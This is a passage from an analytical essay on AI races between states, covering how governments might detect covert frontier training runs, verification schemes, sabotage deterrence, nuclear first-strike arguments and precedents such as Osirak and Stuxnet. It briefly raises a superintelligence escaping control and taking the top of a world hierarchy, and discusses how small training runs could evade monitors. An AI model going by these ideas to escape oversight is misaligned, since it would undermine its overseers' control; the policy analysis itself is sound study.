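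A government that shared the outsiders' error would overestimate the hardware a frontier model takes, and might dismiss smaller sites as harmless. By a rough calculation, a project could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days with about 16,000 H100 chips. This assumes that each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers often use for training. At the Inner Mongolian site's ratio of power to computing, those chips would draw about 34 megawatts, well within the range where Epoch expects to miss sites.

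A covert team would also need hardware for experiments, and algorithms as efficient as Anthropic's. Recursive self-improvement, with many AI researchers running at once, would probably take far more chips than training one model. But those chips could be in a data centre that everyone knows about and believes is serving customers.

### What the laboratories keep to themselves

Kaplan's charts also revealed three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, identified them and noted that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own index. Anyone who had measured the American lead from public models was therefore using old information, and learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish the charts. The August model had gone undisclosed for about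 as long as the time gap between the best American and Chinese models on sale.

Even the laboratories' internal figures are hard to interpret. Kaplan's charts compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. A spy who stole only the loss figures would have missed this improvement, which came from reinforcement learning. Such training can take little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and yielded far more capability per operation.

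In autumn 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with a high degree of access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A foreign agency with a good source inside Anthropic might therefore learn everything the company's staff knew and still not know how close a recursion was.

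### Speed, dispersal and spying

Arnold finds four problems with watching a rival under MAIM, the first being that compute, chips and data centres are poor proxies for its progress. He wants governments to follow algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data just as closely. The cases of R1 and Claude support his view. But most of what he would add exists only in a company's code and its researchers' heads, so following his advice would mean more spying.

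A laboratory might also make a sudden breakthrough and use it before its rival understood what had happened. Arnold mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days. Nothing in the record of AI progress so far looks like that. But slower progress could also surprise a government if models months ahead of the public ones can already exist without its knowledge.

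Development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with many worksites. He thinks China can observe its rival more easily, because American companies are lax about security while Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. American analysts can at least examine the models that Chinese companies publish openly. Dispersal hampers saboteurs as well, though Arnold treats it purely as a problem for observers. A government that may have missed some of its rival's projects can't be sure that an attack would stop them all.

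Finally, spying can cause a crisis. An agent who enters a laboratory's network to check its progress can also steal its methods, and the victim cannot tell which the agent came for. Each side has reason to tighten its security and to spread false reports that make its work look less advanced. Arnold notes that botched spying missions nearly led to dangerous escalation in the Cold War.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that a sabotage regime needs projects to be secure enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. They doubt that such a regime stays stable without high visibility. They thought visibility was probably high in 2025, because frontier training took many thousands of advanced chips. Frontier training still does, but 16,000 chips are much easier to overlook than 100,000.

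### How often a warning would be right

Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Even a good warning system would raise many such false alarms, because real surges are rare.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is near a dangerous threshold. Its system catches 90 per cent of real cases and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless ones. These rates are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 such situations, the system would flag 18 of the 20 real cases and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 warnings, about 16 per cent, would be correct.

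| Assumption changed | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| System catches every real case | 17% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 5% | 27% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 65% |
| Prior chance is 10% instead of 2% | 50% |
| Two independent warnings | 62% |

Cutting false alarms makes a warning much more reliable, while catching the last few real cases barely helps. Two independent warnings are much better than one, but a satellite image and a customs record of the same chip delivery are not independent. The effect of a warning also depends on what a leader already believes. A frightened leader who put the chance at 10 per cent beforehand will read the same signal as even odds.

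An agency would also repeat its assessment. If it made a fresh one every month with the same error rate, a harmless rival would have a 72 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year. Officials might start to ignore the alarms, much as Israel's costly alert in May 1973 made the next one harder to justify.

A 16 per cent probability can be high enough to act on. If a leader thinks that missing a real threat would be ten times as bad as attacking needlessly, an attack looks worthwhile at any probability above about 9 per cent. Arnold has this in mind when he writes that the consequences of a missed threat become existential. The calculation favours restraint only if the leader also recognises that a needless attack on a nuclear power could be existential.

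### Whether ambiguity provokes or restrains

In her chapter of Kreps et al., the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and red lines. She compares this period to the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster development could be stabilizing if rivals could track it through published evaluations, computing footprints and similar signs. AGI might then help governments forecast how a crisis would unfold.

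Speed and visibility need not come together, however. Visibility should help if a threatened government is able to stop. Speed alone makes a shift in power steeper, which leads to war in Powell's model, and a fast, close race gives both sides more to hide. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, considers speed a danger in its own right because it leads companies to cut corners. He writes that they sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months and now give outside testers days or weeks. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the murky period will be short whatever governments do.

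Other contributors think uncertainty can restrain leaders. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect that any country with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last, and so would be less tempted to do something dramatic with it. Mueller doubts that a less predictable world would be much more prone to war, because leaders dislike going to war when they know the risks are large. If they are right, ambiguity helps keep the peace because no country sees a clear moment to attack.

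A country that can't measure its lead may hesitate to exploit it, but the country behind may fear that the lead is larger than it looks, and Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that such a fear can be justified. In July 1914, too, governments knowingly took large risks because they thought waiting was worse. Ambiguity probably restrains governments while they consider the danger remote, but it does very little to calm them once they are afraid.

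Hendrycks and Khoja defend a different kind of ambiguity, about where a state's own red line lies. They cite vague American threats to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, and note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. They also point out that laws work well with loose terms such as "reasonable". They expect talks to make the red line clearer over time.

The power-grid example fits poorly because everybody notices a blackout. In a recursion, the state running it would not know exactly where the line was, and its rival would not know whether that state had crossed it.

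### Verification and its price

Several proposals would let states show each other what they are doing, so that neither had to guess:

- **Checks on chips and power.** MAIM's location checks, and the compute tracking, hardware audits and energy monitoring that Kreps suggests, could expose smuggling or a large undeclared site, but would reveal little about what the chips were computing.
- **Declared training runs.** Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a demanding version, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute in advance. Chips would use cryptography to attest to how they had been used, without disclosing the training method. This could catch a large secret run on covered chips, but not one on other hardware or one efficient enough to stay under the limit.
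- **Published measurements.** Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides up its compute. These figures bear directly on recursion, but a rival would have to believe them.
- **Inspectors.** Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Inspectors have the best chance of learning what a training run is for, and they would see the most secrets.

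The Claude disclosures make it harder to choose a limit for declared runs. A limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 for domestic regulation. This threshold can work where companies report honestly to their own government. But a foreign monitor looking for violations would have to detect 1,600 H100s running for three months, which is nearly impossible by satellite.

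Daley looks to the nuclear test ban for lessons. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures from seismologists. Opponents of a ban also played up a real technique for muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity, and treated any chance of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

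He expects the same quarrel over AI, made worse by a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage limits what inspectors can see. This leaves its rival with doubts, which domestic opponents use to demand more access, and those demands increase the fear of espionage. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because an AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in chip records can also work out a laboratory's schedule and weak points.

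In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe explain why AI is so hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. States accepted inspections of nuclear power plants partly because an inspector who toured one learned little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, and both are used throughout the economy. An inspector checking a model's purpose would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners used it, which would expose both military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They would prefer that leading states and companies agree to build military AI with distinct hardware or safety protocols, so that others could recognize it. That might help with drones, but it would not reveal recursive self-improvement in a commercial data centre.

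Although Anthropic and METR were on good terms during the METR assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they rested on redacted evidence. Daley wants a similar arrangement between states, which he calls filterability. Inspectors would report whether a state had complied, and that state could check exactly what they had collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile government.

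An agreement could be useful even if it didn't prove that no secret project exists. If declarations and chip records ruled out nine out of ten false alarms, a warning in the earlier example would be right about 65 per cent of the time instead of 16. Governments would receive far fewer warnings but would be more inclined to act on them. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected this would lose part of its advantage by alerting its rivals, and its projects would be the ones they most wanted to see.

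## Expert assessments of what a first move would gain

A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has a reason to hide its projects, and its rivals have a reason to attack them. Whether these are good reasons depends on what either side would gain from a first move, which could be sabotage, theft or reaching AGI first. The table shows what each side would have the day after such a move.

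| First move | What the state gains | What its rival still has |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a rival's training run | Weeks or months of delay | Its data centres, staff, earlier models and armed forces |
| Destroying a rival's data centres | A longer delay | Its staff, any models stored elsewhere and its armed forces |
| Stealing a rival's model weights | A copy of the model | The original and everything else |
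| Reaching AGI first | A better model, and as many copies as its chips can run | Its own models, its spies and its armed forces |

In every row of the table, the rival keeps its nuclear and conventional forces. Israel's air strike in 1967 destroyed aircraft that could have bombed Israel, whereas destroying a data centre would leave the rival's missiles and submarines intact. Armed forces that relied on AI run in that data centre would become less efficient, but they could still retaliate.

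Sabotage would mostly gain the attacker time. Chinese models have recently been about three to six months behind the leading models, so an attack that delayed American companies by six months might let China catch up. The United States could then damage Chinese data centres and restore its lead. A delay would decide the outcome only if the attacker could finish the race before the victim recovered or retaliated. Even then, how much winning matters depends on how much power it gives the winner over everyone else, and experts disagree sharply about that.

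### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

James Fearon, whose gunslinger model gives the condition for a worthwhile first strike, wrote about AGI for the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Like Schelling, he thinks the size of the nuclear explosion mattered less than the ability to devastate a country without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no power can safely invade it. The United States has thousands more warheads but still cannot make North Korea stop building them. Even if AGI made a country many times richer, the country could not use that wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

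Fearon compares an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. To avoid being outbid, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of machines, programs and people would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody can test, even if AGI were brilliant at analysing sensor data. The defender can also add decoys, or hide weapons on the seabed or even inside the attacker's country.

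An invented example shows how hard it is to destroy every weapon in an arsenal. Suppose a state has 200 nuclear weapons and its attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is about 13 per cent. Even if the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

The example assumes that the failures are independent, but a cyberattack might disable many weapons at once through a shared flaw. Fearon answers that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and can protect radio messages with random codes kept on paper. The effect of cutting communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

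He thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. The other side could use missiles that change course at random, surround them with decoys, and program their targets before launch so that they need no further signals. If the shield still worked, the other side could smuggle bombs across the border. Smugglers already move huge quantities of drugs, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

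Some of these limits would apply to any machine, however intelligent. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no amount of analysis can predict the choice before the order goes out.

Inventions also take time to become weapons. If AGI produced a superb design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, work out thousands of production details and reorganize military units around the new equipment. Those people have conflicting interests and often keep what they know to themselves. Fearon therefore expects the biggest military gains to go to the state that uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient. He thinks a state's ability to do this depends more on its government and society than on AGI. The time needed to turn a design into weapons also gives rivals a chance to respond.

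Fearon expects AGI to matter in conventional war. If China had AGI first, better targeting could help it disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves to fire.

He concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, though he considers it fanciful. He also says a state that could find every intrusion in its own military networks while disabling its enemy's might briefly gain a large advantage in conventional war, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

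Fearon's concession about crises matters more for the comparison with 1914. AGI could make a nuclear first strike more likely to succeed, though not certain to. He doubts that a leader would plan such an attack in cold blood, and worries more about each side fearing that the other will strike first in an intense crisis or the first days of a war. Some of the steps states would take to protect their arsenals could also be dangerous. AGI might therefore create a first-strike problem between nuclear forces even if neither side gained anything by hitting data centres first.

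### The case for decisive weapons

Hendrycks and Khoja think that sole possession of superintelligence would be fundamentally different from ordinary military superiority, which they describe as damaging but bearable for the weaker side. They mention advanced missile defences, new kinds of drones and cyberweapons that could cause comprehensive destruction. But they think the speed of invention matters more than any one weapon, and that a sole owner might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

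Jim Mitre of RAND gave the US Senate Armed Services Committee a more specific example (The Washington Times, 2025). An AGI might be so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that a first cyber strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. That would be a first-strike advantage in cyberwarfare, but it would not stop the victim from retaliating with missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja have the harder case to make. The leader would have to defeat every means of delivering a nuclear weapon, including any that its rivals adopted in response, while Fearon's argument requires only that a few weapons survive. Decoys, dispersal and isolated networks already exist, but the superweapons do not. Hendrycks and Khoja also say little about how the leader would manufacture and test new designs so quickly. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a former White House technology official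 both sided with Fearon in an interview with Rodriguez, arguing that secure second-strike forces would limit the dominance AI could bring.

But Fearon shows only that a nuclear state could avoid conquest. It might still lose a war over Taiwan, or become economically insignificant, with its arsenal intact. His argument about time would also weaken if AI and robots could build factories much faster than people do. Fearon rejects settling such disputes by imagining an AGI that can do anything physics allows. If that were a sound basis for policy, he argues, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere. Racing to build one would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

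A state might also be able to dominate a rival but choose not to. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates a decisive advantage, which makes failure against any opponent very unlikely, from an overwhelming one, which also lets a state succeed with almost no sacrifice. With only a decisive advantage, American leaders might leave China's government alone because overthrowing it would put some American cities at risk and divert resources from rapid growth at home. China could not count on that restraint, though. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build systems without this safeguard, but he doubts that the United States would accept this constraint.

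The state that wins a race to superintelligence might not keep control of it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe three dangers of racing. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: a rival may pull ahead, and the race may start a war. They consider the third, losing control of the AI, to be new. A state that reached superintelligence first might put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, or the AI might take that place instead.

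This possibility lowers the value of winning, so it should make a government less eager to race. But it also gives rivals another reason for sabotage, as MAIM's supporters point out.

### When a preventive attack is most likely

Burdette and Demelash approach the problem through politics and leave the technical forecasts aside. If progress towards AGI continues, they ask, when would a government choose force? Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their RAND study:

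1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, including how large, fast and lasting it would be
2. how well the available forms of attack would work
3. what those attacks would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as intolerable demands once the rival is stronger.

The size of the shift and the cost of fighting also appear in Powell's condition for preventive war. His model leaves out how effective an attack would be, because it assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. Sabotage usually does not settle it, because the victim starts again and the attacker faces the same decision some months later.

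In Powell's one-step example, a declining state gets 5.14 by waiting, out of a future worth 10. Suppose it could use sabotage to postpone the shift in power by one round, at no loss to itself. It would keep the whole yield for two rounds instead of one, and then get 0.46 a round as before. Its total would rise to about 5.63, a gain of 0.49, or roughly 5 per cent of everything at stake. That gain could justify sabotage that is deniable and takes few resources. But a 10 per cent chance that the sabotage would lead to losing everything would lower the state's expected total by about 0.56, so even a fairly small risk of nuclear war would outweigh the gain from delay.

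According to Burdette and Demelash, the danger of war is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Leaders might still risk war if they expected an irreversible shift that would leave them defenseless against enemies intent on destroying them. But they would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway, and few situations would meet all of these conditions.

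Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They found a preventive attack more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

Their variables suggest why. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on uncertain intelligence against a rival that is ahead. A state that already has AGI knows what it could lose, and AGI may have given it better and cheaper ways to attack. In Powell's terms, it is now the declining state, because its advantage will shrink as others catch up.

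A monopoly does not make an attack inevitable. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. Still, if Burdette and Demelash are right, governments should worry more about what the leader might do after it succeeds. The debate about MAIM mostly concerns the other case, in which a state that is behind wants to stop the leader.

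Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to know how powerful AI may become, but those who are convinced may be more willing to attack.

### Beliefs and unequal exchanges

Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that an AI race would cause additional wars only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A leader who expects a rival to become invulnerable next year may attack even if Fearon is right that this cannot happen, much as the generals of 1914 acted on a false belief that the offensive had the advantage.

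*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons why such errors are likely. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so each may think the balance favours it. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had broken into its networks. Rendall and colleagues accept that fears of a first strike may be unjustified, but warn that such fears could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". A weaker state that was losing ground might even let a machine make its nuclear launch decisions.

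Some of these beliefs already appear in public statements. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a slogan is weak evidence of what a president would risk in a crisis. They also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the two governments may not be equally alarmed.

Mueller also explains why the threat of an equal response may not deter an attack on AI projects. A state losing the race expects little from its own AI sector, so it might sacrifice it to wreck the leader's. He compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. A threat to bomb Chinese data centres if China attacked American ones might therefore fail, because Beijing might consider that a good trade. To deter such an attack, the United States would have to threaten something China valued more and persuade China that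 Washington would accept the risk of escalation.

A country that is behind may have a better option than attacking. China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. Sabotaging the American projects would then destroy what China hoped to exploit. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

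This strategy works only if China can follow quickly enough. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would then take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. The first assumption looks less safe after the progress of 2026. The second matters more for a follower. If it took several years to learn to use AGI well, China could start late and still catch up, though its smaller stock of chips would be a handicap.

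### Whether sabotage would be worth attempting

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader in AI would come to dominate, because progress may stay gradual, rivals may steal its models and nuclear forces may remain secure. They also doubt that attacking the leader would work, because it could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread a training run over many sites.

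A defender of MAIM who replied below the article counted stealing weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. But unlike destruction, theft gives the thief a working model, and the victim loses only its lead. The incentive to steal also falls if the thief expects to need the victim's next model, which gives a follower another reason not to attack the leader's data centres.

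Fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. They may also have no obvious moment to act, because the United States could approach superintelligence in steps each too small to justify an attack.

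Even a believable threat might not stop the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could still be useful against a determined rival, because the rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and threats aimed at recursion might steer it towards safer methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but a weaker one of MAIM as deterrence, which should work without anyone carrying out the threat.

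Delaney later estimated how likely MAIM is to work as its supporters describe, taking China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 per cent. If that happened, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

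The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of damaging sabotage and about a 17 per cent chance that the United States would refuse to back down afterwards. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and changing each by ten points would change the results considerably. They are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of war, because Delaney thinks most sabotage would be cyberattacks or deniable damage. He thinks missile strikes are much less likely, and nuclear attacks less likely still.

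### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to discourage a preventive attack under three headings.

| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Defences, concealment and spare capacity make success less likely. A state may also destroy its rival's means of attack. | The state pays most of the costs in advance, and its rival can look for whatever remains unprotected. |
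| Threaten and respond | The prospect of retaliation makes an attack too costly. | A rival may not believe threats to punish small attacks, or may expect to stay anonymous. |
| Reassure and reward | Transparency, shared technology or deliberate vulnerability makes peace more attractive. | Suspicion fades slowly, and states can break their promises. |

Protection works badly when attackers risk almost nothing by trying. An army will not usually attack with a 2 per cent chance of success, because failure would mean losing lives and equipment, but hackers may try anyway. Threats of retaliation work best against large attacks. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and China would have to consider that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons. A government that sabotaged a training run and hoped it would look like an accident would worry less about retaliation. Mueller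 therefore values better ways of identifying attackers, which strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone who has not attacked.

Some of these measures conflict. MAIM's supporters want data centres away from cities, but Mueller notes that putting them near people can make a threat to retaliate more believable. A state also cannot make its AI sector both safe enough to discourage an attack and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Mueller doubts that deliberate vulnerability would be easy to arrange in the United States, where the AI sector is large, has a lot of duplication and is owned by many private companies.

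Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". It combines a formal commitment not to preempt the other side's progress with better intelligence about foreign AI programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and greater resilience in both the AI industry and society as a whole. He includes society because he expects the path to superintelligence to bring a series of separate dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure or AI-designed pathogens. Many of these would come from terrorists or AI systems themselves, and striking another state's data centres would do little about them.

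Mazarr admits that pledges alone would not be enough while the United States and China trust each other so little. His other measures could undermine the reassurance that pledges offer. Each side would spy harder on the other and invest to keep up, and its rival may have trouble telling whether it is trying to keep up or to win.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy depends less on trust. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolved. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

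The countermeasures in the Rideout strategy follow from Fearon's argument. If a rival's AGI cannot produce a decisive weapon before others adapt, a state that adapts quickly has less to fear from coming second. Quick adaptation reduces the motive for attack, while stronger data centres only reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. Neither would prevent a loss of control over AI, and Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put more effort into AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

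Resilience has wide support. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres if AGI turns out to need huge amounts of computing. But Delaney warns that if cyberattacks on a project become too difficult, a rival may consider bombing it instead. Supporters of MAIM might therefore prefer laboratories not to adopt the strictest cybersecurity.

Hardening also takes years, and a rival can watch much of it happen. A rival that already fears an American monopoly may decide to attempt sabotage before the work is finished, while sabotage would still be effective. Hardening could therefore temporarily create the same pressure to act early that it is meant to remove. The safest time to start is before either government believes that AGI is near.

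## Past attacks on nuclear plants and data centres

Preemptive attacks on mobilizing armies are rare, but governments have attacked unfinished nuclear programmes several times. These raids are probably a closer precedent for a strike on an AI project, which would also be a preventive attack on an unfinished capability and would also leave the victim's armed forces intact. The value of such an attack depends on how much time it gains and what the victim does afterwards.

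Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes Allied attacks during the Second World War on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. Germany then tried to move its heavy water out of the country, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The Allies could keep attacking because they were already at war, whereas a state that struck in peacetime would risk starting a war each time.

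### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and Israel had no casualties. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed an Iraqi bomb by as much as 15 years. Dan Reiter, who also counted preemptive wars, argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that it caused no substantial delay.

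Part of the disagreement is about how soon the reactor would have produced enough plutonium for a bomb. Even the most compact design needs about 5 kilograms, and Reiter collected estimates of the reactor's yearly output that differ by a factor of eight.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
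| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to hide plutonium production from the French technicians who were always at the reactor. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. Reiter thinks the French would have noticed and stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while weapons work continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their sites. Some of this evidence comes from former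 Iraqi scientists who contradict one another, so the figures are rough.

Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett credits the raid because it pushed Iraq from making plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved very difficult. Reiter disputes Tamsett's defence of the raid. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

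In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources and partly agrees with both men. She found that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced that programme onto a slower technical path. Her study called the earlier Iraqi effort "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted by USC Dornsife.

Her account fits the evidence best, and it suggests that Israel's gain was partly luck. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war and inspections that followed ended his programme before it produced a bomb. If he had not invaded, the raid might have left Israel facing a larger and better hidden Iraqi effort by the mid-1990s. A state that attacks to gain time still needs something else to stop the programme, and it may not be able to bring that about.

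### Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and their estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years. Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

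After Stuxnet, Iran built up its own hacking units rather than going to war, and American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with attacks on American banks. This is the best evidence that a state can sabotage a rival's weapons programme without starting a war, but Iran was much weaker than either suspected attacker, and China would have more ways to respond.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes, the estimate was nine months to a year. The attack therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need if it decided to build a weapon.

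According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts believed before the strikes that Iran would need at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought it could make a crude device in 15 days. The estimates differed partly because they were for different weapons. But since the Americans and Israelis disagreed this much about a programme they had watched for decades, estimates of how far an attack would set back an AI project deserve even less confidence.

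The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. After two months of fighting, the American estimate had not changed. Most of the new strikes hit conventional military targets, and some analysts told Slattery and colleagues that few large nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely.

Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has been unable to check this stock since the 2025 bombing. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of every site affected by those strikes. Iran told the agency in November that talks about monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening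 further attacks.

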